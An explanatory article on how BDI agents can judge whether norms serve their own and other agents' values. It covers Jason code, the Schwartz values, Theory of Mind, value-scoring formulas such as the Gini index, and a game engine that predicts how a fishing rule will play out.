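# How BDI Agents Judge Whether Norms Fit Their Own and Others' Values

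## Background: BDI agents, norms, values and Theory of Mind

A BDI agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning over explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Engineers use such agents where several programs, often acting for different people, share an environment, which usually needs rules. Whether a rule is good depends on what the agents, or the people they act for, care about. Since 2019, a group of researchers in Barcelona has been working on agents that can judge this themselves and estimate how another agent would judge it.

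Alice and Bob are two agents, each steering a fishing boat for its owner on the same stretch of water. Somebody proposes a rule that the first boat to reach a spot may keep it for the day. Alice's owner has told her to look after equality, and Bob's owner has told him to look after achievement. Alice wants to know whether the rule would lead to equal outcomes, as she understands equality, and whether Bob will think it serves achievement, as he understands achievement. Bob's judgement is harder to get because Alice cannot look inside his program. She needs it because Bob would also have to live under the rule, and a proposal he is bound to reject is no use to her. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023), a doctoral thesis, takes this pair of judgements as its main research goal.

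### The BDI reasoning cycle

An agent's beliefs are what it currently holds true about the world, itself and other agents, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are the states of the world it would like to bring about, and these may contradict one another. Its intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing, and these must be consistent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes three sides to the BDI model: the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planning agents, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's logic for the three notions, and the programming languages that use them as data structures.

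The agent repeats the same cycle. It perceives its surroundings, and a belief revision function merges the new percepts into its existing beliefs and keeps the two consistent. The agent then generates desires from its updated beliefs and current intentions, and a filter turns the desires that look achievable into intentions. Finally, the agent selects a plan for an intention and acts, which changes the world. In most implementations, the agent chooses among plans that a programmer wrote in advance and does not invent its own.

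Jason is a widely known language for writing such agents. It implements AgentSpeak, an abstract language by Rao, and a program in it consists of little more than an initial belief base and a library of plans, as *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes. A fragment of Alice's program might look like this:

```
stock(low).
free(north_bank)[source(bob)].

+!fish(Spot) : free(Spot) <- sail_to(Spot); cast_net.
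```

The first two lines are beliefs. Jason attaches a source to every belief, and the second line records Bob as the source of Alice's belief that the north bank is free. The last line is a plan. The part before the colon is the event that triggers it, here a new goal to fish at some spot (the capital letter marks a variable). The part between the colon and the arrow is the context, a condition that must follow from Alice's beliefs. The actions come after the arrow. Given the goal `!fish(north_bank)`, Jason sets `Spot` to `north_bank`, finds the matching belief, and turns the plan into an intention. Without that belief the plan would not apply, and if no other plan did either, the goal would fail. The official Jason tutorial explains that if several plans fit, the interpreter takes the first one whose context holds. Each pass through the cycle handles one event and executes one action, according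 to *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016), so an agent with several intentions under way can still react to new events between steps.

Most agents that now attract attention run on large language models and work differently from BDI agents. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a classic knowledge base stores a new fact permanently and in a form that anyone can inspect, whereas a language model uses a fact from its prompt without changing its weights. The classic approach is brittle, because someone has to write the knowledge down, and a question outside it gets no answer. But a program can list explicit beliefs and temporarily replace them with somebody else's, which matters a great deal to Alice.

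As Montes observes, the standard BDI cycle has no component for representing another agent's mind. It also has no separate component for values. Agiollo and Omicini include an agent's values among its desires, along with its goals and preferences.

### Norms and their enforcement

Researchers on multi-agent systems use the word *norm* for two things. One is a convention, a pattern of behaviour that spreads until most agents follow it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates how conventions change. Each ordinary agent copies whichever of two behaviours its neighbours have shown more often, counting the current step and a fixed number of past steps. A committed minority moves about the network and never switches behaviour, and in many configurations the whole population eventually adopts the minority's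 behaviour. The model contains no stated rule that an agent could examine to judge whether the convention is a good idea.

Montes reserves the word "norm" for prescriptions, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit something. A prescription usually has a condition, a modality (obligation, prohibition or permission) and a target, which is an action or a state of affairs. For example, if a boat already occupies a spot, another boat must not cast its net there. These norms are normally stored outside the agents, in a data structure that the agents can read and reason about, so Alice can assess a norm before anybody has followed it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead distinguishes norms from conventions by whether a pattern of sanctioning supports them, since conventions spread by the weight of precedent alone. If the other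 fishers punish people for breaking an unwritten habit, that habit is a norm under this definition but probably a convention under Montes's.

A prescribed norm needs some means of enforcement. Regimentation makes violation impossible, as when the harbour's control system refuses to release a net at an occupied spot. Enforcement by sanction leaves the forbidden action available but penalises it or rewards compliance; somebody must then detect the violation, and either another agent or the platform must impose the fine. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025), a paper on the logic of changing rules, represents both methods in a diagram of the system's states, with arrows for the moves between them. A regimenting norm redirects the forbidden arrow back to its starting state, so the attempt has no effect. A sanctioning norm allows the move but leads to a copy of the usual next state in which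 a fine also applies.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a limit of regimentation. When a norm concerns a physical state rather than an action, a designer can block the commands that would violate it but cannot rule out a violation. For example, the harbour can refuse every boat once the fish stock nears some minimum, but disease could still push the stock below that level.

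Under either kind of enforcement, a norm changes which states the system can reach and how likely each one is. The Barcelona method relies on this effect. Montes calls a norm aligned with a value if introducing it makes outcomes that are good by that value more likely. Sanctions make the outcomes harder to predict, because an agent may decide that breaking the norm is worth the fine.

### Values as goals

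The research takes its notion of a value from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* lists five features. Values are beliefs tied to emotion. They refer to desirable goals. They go beyond particular actions and situations, which distinguishes them from norms. They serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. Each person ranks them by importance. A later summary, Schwartz (2022), adds a sixth feature, which is that the trade-off between relevant values guides behaviour, since almost any action bears on more than one value.

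Values differ in the goals they express. Schwartz derives these goals from three needs that all humans share: biological needs, coordinated interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. He arrives at ten broad values, which form a circle. The table lists them in order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
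| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or breach expectations | Conservation |
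| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Seeking personal success tends to strengthen one's authority over others, so achievement is compatible with power, but it tends to obstruct helping people who need one's help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers added survey items for values they thought the list had missed, and they found no further basic value. However, the number of values depends partly on how finely they are divided, and *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) distinguishes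 19 instead of ten.

Some evidence also suggests that people's values help predict which rules they will favour. The European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who prioritised tradition and conformity tended to disagree, while those who prioritised universalism and hedonism tended to agree. Alice similarly tries to infer from Bob's values which rules he will favour.

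Montes takes from Schwartz the step from an abstract value to a concrete goal and the idea that values exist for social life, but she does not use his ten values or the circle. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023), a short position paper with the same title as the thesis, illustrates the step with gender equality. At work, the goal is equal recognition for equal work, in pay and promotion, while at home it is an even split of the chores. Two agents can therefore hold the same value but attach different goals to it. If Alice is wrong about which goal Bob attaches to a value, her predictions about him will be off to the extent that the goal she assumes differs from his.

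The Barcelona researchers chose to judge norms by their outcomes, whereas in Schwartz's theory people use values to judge actions as well as results. The researchers state openly that, on their view, no norm is moral in itself. A deontologist, who holds that some acts are right or wrong regardless of their consequences, would reject that. In practice, this choice affects what the description of an outcome must include. Suppose Bob cared about tradition and disliked the first-come rule because it displaces an old custom of taking turns. A forecast of catches would miss his objection unless the description of each outcome also recorded whether the custom had survived.

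### Theory of Mind

Theory of Mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to reason from them. Psychologists test for it in children with a story about two dolls. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The psychologists then ask where Sally will look for the ball when she returns. From about the age of four, children say the basket, and so attribute to Sally a belief they know to be false. Alice needs the same skill because she must work out how Bob judges the rule, even when she thinks he is wrong.

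Logicians write $B_{A}\varphi$ for "Alice believes that $\varphi$". Let $\varphi$ be the statement that the rule serves achievement. Then $B_{A}\varphi$ is an ordinary belief and involves no Theory of Mind. First-order Theory of Mind has the form $B_{A}B_{B}\varphi$, "Alice believes that Bob believes that $\varphi$", and second-order has the form $B_{A}B_{B}B_{A}\varphi$, "Alice believes that Bob believes that Alice believes that $\varphi$". In general, a statement of order $n$ has $n+1$ belief operators, one for the agent doing the reasoning and one for each perspective it adopts. Alice can hold both $B_{A}\neg\varphi$ and $B_{A}B_{B}\varphi$ without contradiction, because she can think that the rule does not serve achievement and also think that Bob believes it does. Her question about Bob is first-order. Second-order reasoning becomes useful if the two start to bargain and Bob's offers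 depend on what he thinks Alice wants.

Researchers disagree about how people do this. According to theory-theory, people infer mental states from a folk psychology, which is mostly unspoken general knowledge about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's position and run their own mental processes as if they were there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* therefore calls the first account theory-driven and the second process-driven. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, objects to theory-theory because storing a great many theories about other people would be wasteful. He also lists a third account, in which the brain has a specialised module for the task, and notes that several authors want to move beyond the opposition between theory-theory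 and simulation theory.

Cuzzolin counts the BDI model as a case of theory-theory, since whoever adopts it has already settled on a theory of what minds contain. The Barcelona agents lean towards simulation, because Alice would replace her own beliefs with her estimate of Bob's and then reason as she always does. Both descriptions fit, since the reasoning is Alice's own but the estimate comes from rules that somebody wrote about Bob. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about another agent should fall back on its own way of thinking. This default is sensible for reasoning but risky for values, because Alice would then assume that Bob shares her idea of a fair catch.

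### From normative systems to value awareness

Work on norms is older than work on values. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* traces it through the electronic institutions of Marc Esteva and colleagues (2001). These institutions specify roles and norms in machine-readable form and use software to admit agents and apply sanctions. In 2012, Jeremy Pitt and colleagues turned Elinor Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions that manage common resources into logical axioms that a program could run.

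At the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman and colleagues developed a formal account of how norms relate to values, first presented in 2019 and posted online in 2021. The account assesses a norm by how far the norm promotes a value in future states of the world. In 2021, Montes and Sierra presented a method that searches for the norms that best promote values such as equality, and tested it on a simulated tax system. The 2023 thesis combined this work with a language for describing rules and a Theory of Mind for BDI agents. In all of this work, humans supply the values and define what they mean. Montes and colleagues want the agents, rather than a designer outside the system, to fit norms to these values.

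The group now calls its programme *value awareness*. In the 2023 position paper, an agent was value-aware if it had an explicit representation of what its values mean in practice and could use it to interpret the state of the system. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) broadens the definition to a system that identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. Judging norms from Bob's perspective falls under abiding by values, and Osman expects it to help agents negotiate over norms. She describes value-based explanation as underdeveloped. Other researchers also work on learning values. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks to recover explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations.

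## Giving a value a meaning that a program can compute

Alice's owner has told her to look after equality. Before she can judge a rule by it, somebody has to decide what equality means for two fishing boats. It could mean equal earnings, equal catches or equal access to the best spots, and each would need a different measurement. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, express this decision as a semantics function, which scores every possible state of a system by one value:

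$$f_v : S \to [-1, 1]$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $v$ is the value. A score near +1 means the state strongly promotes the value, a score near -1 means the state strongly opposes it, and a score near 0 is neutral.

Montes and Sierra base the function on the goal that a value gives rise to in a given situation, because a program can check how far a state meets a goal. This also gives the designer full control over what the value means. However, each function fits only one system, so a formula for fishing income can't be used for household chores.

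### Equality as a number

For economic equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For $n$ agents with incomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average income $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The index $G$ is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has all the income. A semantics function must range from -1 for the worst state to +1 for the best, so the function is $f = 1 - 2G$.

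Suppose Alice earns 10 and Bob earns 5. The sum includes the difference of 5 twice, once for each person, which gives 10. The average income is 7.5, so the denominator is 2 × 4 × 7.5 = 60. So $G$ is 10/60, or about 0.17, and $f$ is about 0.67.

For any two incomes $a$ and $b$, the index simplifies to

$$G = \frac{|a-b|}{2(a+b)}$$

If neither income is negative, the difference between them cannot exceed their sum, so $G$ cannot exceed 0.5 and $f$ cannot fall below 0. Even when Alice gets all the income, $f$ is 0, which is supposed to mean that the state is neutral about equality.

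The problem comes from the size of the group, because $G$ reaches a maximum of only $(n-1)/n$, when one of $n$ agents has everything. Montes and Sierra wrote the formula for a simulated tax system with 200 agents, where $f$ can fall to -0.99. Montes later uses it unchanged for two fishers. Dividing $G$ by its maximum would restore the full range, and for two agents this gives $1 - 4G$. The table compares both versions with another meaning of equality that Montes considers, the ratio of the lower income to the higher one, rescaled to run from -1 to +1.

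| Alice's and Bob's incomes | $G$ | $1 - 2G$ | $1 - 4G$ | $2 \cdot \min/\max - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | -0.33 | -0.6 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two agents, all three formulas rank outcomes the same way, but they can still lead to different choices when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one rule always gives Alice 10 and Bob 4, while another gives Alice 10 and Bob an even chance of 10 or nothing. The first rule scores higher under $1 - 2G$, with 0.57 against an average of 0.5 for the second. The second scores higher under the ratio formula, with an average of 0 against -0.2 for the first.

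In larger groups, the formulas can rank outcomes differently even when the outcomes are certain. If three boats earn 20, 20 and 1, the Gini index is 0.31, and if they earn 10, 1 and 1, it is 0.5. The first outcome therefore ranks higher under the Gini formula, but the second ranks higher under the ratio formula, which uses only the earnings of the richest and poorest boats.

Montes writes a semantics function as an inference rule in the agent's belief base. For the two boats, it might look like this in Jason:

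```
value(equality, fishers, Score) :-
    income(alice, A) & income(bob, B) &
    gini([A, B], G) & Score = 1 - 2*G.
```

Here `fishers` names the interaction. The rule looks up both incomes among Alice's beliefs, calls a helper rule to compute their Gini index and returns the score. So if she doesn't know about some of Bob's earnings, her score will differ from that of an observer who does. The rule is itself an ordinary item in her belief base, so she can replace it.

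Montes gives Alice four more functions for the fishery. Achievement is Alice's earnings divided by the productivity of the best spot. Power scores +1 if she wins a fight or a race for a spot, -1 if she loses one, and 0 otherwise. Benevolence scores +1 if there has been no fight or race and -1 otherwise. Conformity concerns rules that let her announce a spot in advance. She scores +1 if she goes to the spot she announced, -1 if she goes elsewhere, and 0 if she was not the announcer. The last three functions cannot be computed from a description of the outcome that lists only incomes.

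### Preferences over states

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, score pairs of states instead of single states. They write $\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s, s')$ for how much agent $\alpha$ prefers state $s'$ to state $s$ with respect to value $v$, on a scale from -1 to 1. Their example is a repeated game in which two players accumulate gains. A round might, for instance, take the players from 9 each to 18 for the agent and 9 for the other player. They offer four formulas that an agent might use to score such a change with respect to equality.

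| What the agent is meant to prefer | Score for moving from (9, 9) to (18, 9) |
|---|---|
| More equal gains | -0.5 |
| More equal gains, provided its own gain is not lower | 0.25 |
| A higher gain for itself, provided equality is not lower | 0.25 |
| A higher gain for itself, whatever happens to equality | 0.5 |

The two middle formulas do not match their descriptions. Both give the move a positive score, even though it makes the players less equal and so gives an agent of either kind no reason to welcome it.

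Alice can turn any semantics function into preferences by subtracting the old state's score from the new state's and halving the result to keep it in range. The reverse is not always possible, because an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no scores for single states can reproduce. Preferences over pairs of states can also capture attitudes that depend on where the agent started, but the designer needs a formula that works for every pair.

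Sierra and colleagues require the formula to depend on properties relevant to the value. For equality between men and women, equal pay and equal parental leave are relevant, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not. They give no general method for turning such properties into a number. *Social Practices* (2022) uses a weaker representation of each value, a partial order on states, which ranks some pairs of states as better and worse and may leave others unranked. An action promotes the value if it leads to a better state. Alice could use such an order to tell that a rule helps, but not how much it helps.

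### Taxonomies of concepts and properties

A formula does not show why someone chose it. To preserve those reasons, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) model a value as a graph in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*. General concepts are at the top, narrower ones are below them, and measurable properties are at the bottom.

One example is fairness in uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who asked for help and never offered any. That meaning did not suit a community of volunteers supporting older people, because the older people mostly ask for help and do not volunteer. For this community, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The graph includes both meanings under fairness, each with its own property. The property for even sharing requires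 the actual distribution of tasks to be within a set distance of a perfectly even one.

Each concept and property also has an importance, here between -1 and 1, which can change with the context. The volunteers supporting older people assign an importance of 0 to the two properties for balanced give and take, so they have no effect, and an importance of 0.9 to even sharing. The importance of a general concept must be an average of the importances directly below it, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

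To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply how far it satisfies each property by that property's importance, add the results and divide by the number of properties. In their example, a community satisfies balanced give and take (importance 1) to degree 0.5 and even sharing (importance 0.5) to degree 0.9, so it scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. They call this a weighted average, but a weighted average would divide by the total importance. Under their formula, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, and scores from communities with different importances are hard to compare.

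Two agents can use a taxonomy to locate a disagreement, for example by finding that they both care about fairness and differ only about what falls directly under it. Properties can refer to actions as well as outcomes, so an agent can hold that lying is never acceptable. But the designer has to supply the concepts, links, properties and importances. In the uHelp graph, the concept of fair reward has no property yet, so a program cannot evaluate it.

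### Labels on transitions

Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon attach values to the transitions between states. Each transition is a joint action, made up of one action by each agent. Its label for each value is + if it promotes the value, - if it demotes it and = if it does neither. *States, goals and values* (2016) explains that the change matters because having 100 dollars promotes wealth only if you had less before.

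Labels can also depend on the action. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2017) gives an example in which Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. Whichever of them goes fishing, the two end up with fish, but only Tom's trip promotes pleasure. A semantics function would not capture this difference unless the state recorded who had fished.

An agent can use the labels to construct arguments of a standard form: in these circumstances I should do this action, because it leads to a state that achieves this goal and promotes this value. Another agent can challenge any part of the argument, for instance by pointing out that the action also demotes a more important value. The original work lists 17 such challenges.

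Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a respondent either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Accepting a low offer promotes both players' money and the proposer's contentment but demotes equality and the respondent's contentment. Even this one-round game needs 48 labels, because it has six values and eight combinations of offer and response.

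*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) objects that such labels do not show what about the two states promotes or demotes the value. It also points out that an agent can have enough of something, since one beer may promote happiness but eight will not. *States, goals and values* had already partly addressed both points. It replaces the labels with rules, for example that a transition promotes a value if a certain goal was false before and is true afterwards. It also allows thresholds above which more of a good no longer counts.

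The rules make disagreements about a value explicit. Mary and Jane each get a better job offer abroad, away from their partners. Both value happiness, but Jane's rule ties it to success and Mary's to living with her partner, so the same move promotes happiness for Jane and demotes it for Mary. Each can now challenge the other's rule, which they couldn't do when all they could see was a plus or a minus.

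| Model | What an agent can infer | What a designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics function | How well any state does by the value | A formula over measurable features of a state |
| Preferences over states | How welcome a change is, even where that depends on the starting point | A formula that covers every pair of states |
| Taxonomy | How well behaviour does by the value, and which narrower concept accounts for it | Concepts, links, properties and importances |
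| Transition labels | Arguments for and against an action | A label for each value on each transition, or rules that produce the labels |

Alice needs numbers because the rules she judges can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. With only labels or a partial order, she could not weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large gain. She could still combine the models, for example by using a taxonomy to record why she has one semantics function rather than another.

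### Combining several values

Alice may care about achievement as well as equality. Montes and Sierra therefore add an aggregation function, which takes the scores for the separate values and returns one overall score between -1 and 1. The usual choice is some form of weighted sum:

$$F(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots + w_m f_m(s)$$

Each weight $w_i$ represents the importance of a value, and the weights add up to 1 so that the result stays in range. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses the linear form because it is simple and easy to interpret. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the assumption behind this form welfarist utilitarian, meaning that values are separate sources of good and the weights determine how much each contributes.

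A weighted sum also assumes a fixed trade-off between values. With equal weights, a gain of 0.3 in achievement always makes up for a loss of 0.3 in equality. Alice's owner might accept that trade-off when the boats earn nearly the same but refuse it when Bob is close to ruin. The weights cannot express this difference, so the designer would have to build it into the semantics function for equality.

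The scores must also be in comparable units. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that the result of a formula such as $2x + y$ depends on how $x$ and $y$ are measured. Suppose the best spot yields 10, and Alice gives equality and achievement the same weight. In the unequal outcome she earns 10 and Bob earns 5, and in the equal outcome they earn 6 each. If equality is scored as $1 - 2G$, the unequal outcome totals 0.67 + 1 = 1.67 and the equal one totals 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so Alice prefers the unequal outcome. If equality is scored as $1 - 4G$, the totals are 1.33 and 1.6, so she prefers the equal one. Her choice changes even though her weights stay the same and both formulas rank the two outcomes the same way on equality.

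Montes and Sierra keep all scores between -1 and 1 to make values easier to compare, but a one-point change in one value may not mean the same as a one-point change in another. Montes presents the unweighted sum of the five values in the fishing example as an illustration that treats them as equally important. However, a fight moves benevolence from +1 to -1, while equality falls only from 1 to 0 when an even split turns into one where Bob gets nothing, so the drop in benevolence counts twice as much in the sum as the drop in equality.

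Ranking values by importance, as people do in Schwartz's theory, does not determine how much of one value is worth a given amount of another either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest expressing every value in terms of one of them, such as money, with each agent setting its own exchange rates. This makes the trade-offs explicit, though some people would refuse to put a price on equality. Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that judging by consequences eventually requires treating values as commensurable, meaning that they can be measured against each other.

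Montes and Sierra's example multiplies the scores for equality and fairness, because they want both values to do well. Scores of 1 and 0.1 average 0.55, but their product is only 0.1. When both scores are negative, they put a minus sign in front of the product to keep the result negative. But when only one score is negative, raising the other makes the result worse. If equality scores -0.5, raising fairness from 0.2 to 1 lowers the result from -0.1 to -0.5. Taking the lower of the two scores would avoid this and would still give a high result only when both values do well.

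### Is the measurement really the value?

Researchers on AI and values often do not specify what they mean by human values, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers. A designer who writes a semantics function at least has to be specific. A critic could object that the result is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can fail to match the value.

The Gini formula gives incomes of 2 and 2 the same score as incomes of 10 and 10. If Alice cared only about that score, she would be as happy with a rule that made both boats equally poor as with one that made them equally rich. The measure of fairness in Montes and Sierra's tax system is an even rougher proxy. They take fairness to mean that tax evaders get punished, and they measure the share $p$ of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth of the population and score it as $2p - 1$. An evader who is poor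 through bad luck counts as much as one who is poor because of fines. If evasion had no effect on wealth, about a fifth of evaders would be in that group, and the score would be about -0.6.

In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that abstract values are hard to quantify, partly because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same value. For example, two people who both value the good of the community can disagree about a polluting factory, one defending it for its jobs and the other opposing it for its pollution. Montes and Sierra would reply that a program cannot use a value until somebody has made it concrete, and that the designer is responsible for doing so. The designer can also add values to cover what one formula leaves out. Adding achievement, for instance, would rule out an outcome in which everyone is equally poor.

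Readers can at least inspect an explicit formula, and uHelp shows why they need to. Osman and d'Inverno's published property for balanced give and take requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and treats higher ratios as better. This is the reverse of what the single mothers wanted, since the member who asks most and offers least gets the best score. A program that only ran the formula would miss the mistake, but a reader can spot it by comparing the formula with the concept above it.

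Another objection is that values have no fixed meaning to write down. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) criticises methods that define values in advance and independently of the context of use, and holds that social context, experience and interaction shape values. This objection is weaker against semantics functions than against a single definition for all purposes, since each function is specific to one setting. Osman and d'Inverno also expect values to vary by community. In the longer *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), they report that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia had categorically different values.

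Tzeng and Dignum warn that a concrete definition of a value can become outdated. To update it, an agent can replace a rule in its belief base while running, and a community can add properties to its taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a version of uHelp that counts only the times a member was chosen to help. Volunteers who were never chosen could not ask for help themselves, so the community could switch to counting offers to help.

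But somebody has to notice that the old meaning no longer fits. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), the context can change between one decision and the next, too quickly for a designer to step in each time. In a bad season, Alice's owner might think that equality requires both crews to earn enough to live on, and care much less about the gap between their earnings. Alice would keep computing the Gini index unless her program already had a rule for bad seasons and a way to recognise one.

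## From written norms to predicted outcomes

A semantics function can score the result of a day's fishing, but it can't score a rule directly. To judge the first-come rule, Alice has to work out what she and Bob would do if it were in force, and what the result would be. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *A computational model of Ostrom’s Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, built software for this step. It takes a written description of an interaction and its rules, turns it into a game, and predicts how the players will behave.

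### Describing an interaction

Elinor Ostrom and colleagues developed the Institutional Analysis and Development framework to study policy. It explains an interaction by its physical conditions, the attributes of the people involved, and the rules. At the fishery, these would be the fishing spots, the speed and strength of the fishers, and rules such as first come, first served. In the short term, people can usually change only the rules, so Montes and colleagues compare rule sets while holding everything else fixed.

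Their Action Situation Language (ASL) expresses all three as a logic program. Every rule has the same form:

```
rule(Id, Type, Priority,
     if Condition then Consequence where Constraints).
```

`Id` names the interaction, and `Type` is one of four.

| Type | What it settles | Example at the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who takes part | Both agents take part |
| Position | Which roles they have | Both are fishers |
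| Choice | Which actions a role allows | A fisher on the shore can sail to any spot |
| Control | What the actions lead to, and how probably | Two fishers who keep meeting at a spot will fight |

Rules with priority 0 describe the situation without any regulation, including the laws of nature. Regulations have higher numbers and override them. For example, these two choice rules let fishers sail anywhere but close spot 1 when its stock is low:

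```
rule(fishers, choice, 0,
     if role(F, fisher) then can(F, go_to_spot(S))
     where [at(F, shore), fishing_spot(S)]).

rule(fishers, choice, 1,
     if role(F, fisher) then ~can(F, go_to_spot(spot1))
     where [at(F, shore), low_stock(spot1)]).
```

The `~` sign cancels the permission that the first rule gives, which removes the action from the game. This is called regimentation. A designer can regiment an obligation by forbidding every action except the required one. A sanction instead leaves the choice rules unchanged and adds a control rule that makes the forbidden action lead to a punishment with some probability.

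Unlike the older Game Description Language, which also describes games as logic programs, ASL can settle conflicts between rules by giving them priorities. But if two rules with the same priority contradict each other, the result depends on the order in which the software processes them. Laws of nature have the lowest priority, so any regulation can override them, and the designer has to make sure that a new rule changes only what people can change.

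### Building the game tree

The game engine turns an ASL description into an extensive-form game, which is a tree of moves whose end points are the possible outcomes. It applies the boundary and position rules once, to fix the players and their roles, and then sets the initial facts. From there it grows the tree in rounds. At each state, the engine works as follows:

1. It finds the choice rules that apply and goes through them from the highest priority to the lowest. It accepts each permission unless a higher-priority rule has cancelled it.
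2. It adds a level of branches for each agent that can act. The agents move at the same time, so the tree also records that none of them knows what the others are choosing.
3. For each combination of actions, it finds the control rules that apply, again starting with the highest priority. It skips a rule if its effects are incompatible with effects already accepted.
4. It carries over every old fact that is compatible with the new ones. If Alice moves and Bob does not, no rule has to state that Bob is still where he was.
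5. If the effects are uncertain, it adds a chance node, with one branch and one probability for each possible next state.

The engine repeats this until the description's ending condition holds or the tree reaches a maximum depth. The user can also set a priority threshold above which the engine ignores all rules. Alice can then keep several rule sets in one file and build a game for each. In the code that AI4Europe hosts, the function `build_full_game` takes the description, the threshold and the maximum number of rounds.

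### Solving the game

The tree contains everything that could happen. To predict what will happen, Alice needs a utility, or a number for how good each end point is for each player, and an assumption about how players choose. For that assumption, Montes and colleagues use subgame perfect equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own, including parts the players never reach.

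The software finds such an equilibrium by backward induction. It solves the last rounds, replaces each with the payoffs the players can expect from it, and repeats this for each earlier round until it reaches the start.

Suppose Bob is already fishing at a spot when Alice arrives. She can leave, or she can break the first-come rule and cast her net. If she casts, Bob can report her or ignore her. Bob loses 1 by reporting her. A warden acts on a quarter of reports, taking 6 from Alice and giving it to Bob.

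| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves | 5 | 10 |
| Alice casts, Bob ignores it | 8 | 4 |
| Alice casts, Bob reports, the warden acts | 2 | 9 |
| Alice casts, Bob reports, the warden does nothing | 8 | 3 |

Bob moves last, so the calculation starts with his choice. Reporting gives him 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.5 on average, which is more than the 4 he gets from not reporting, so he would report. Alice can therefore expect 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5 from casting, which is more than the 5 she gets from leaving, so she casts and breaks the rule.

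The probability of an end point $z$ is the product of the probabilities of all the branches that lead to it:

$$P(z) = \prod_{e \in \text{path}(z)} p(e)$$

Alice casts and Bob reports, each with probability 1, so the outcome with a fine has probability 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The outcome without a fine has probability 0.75, and the other two have probability 0. If the warden acted on three quarters of reports, casting would be worth 3.5 to Alice, and she would leave. The rule starts to deter her when the warden acts on more than half of reports.

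If the harbour keeps the fine, reporting lowers Bob's payoff by 1. He would therefore ignore Alice, and she would cast her net however diligent the warden was. Subgame perfection rules out a threat by Bob to report her, because he would be worse off if he carried it out.

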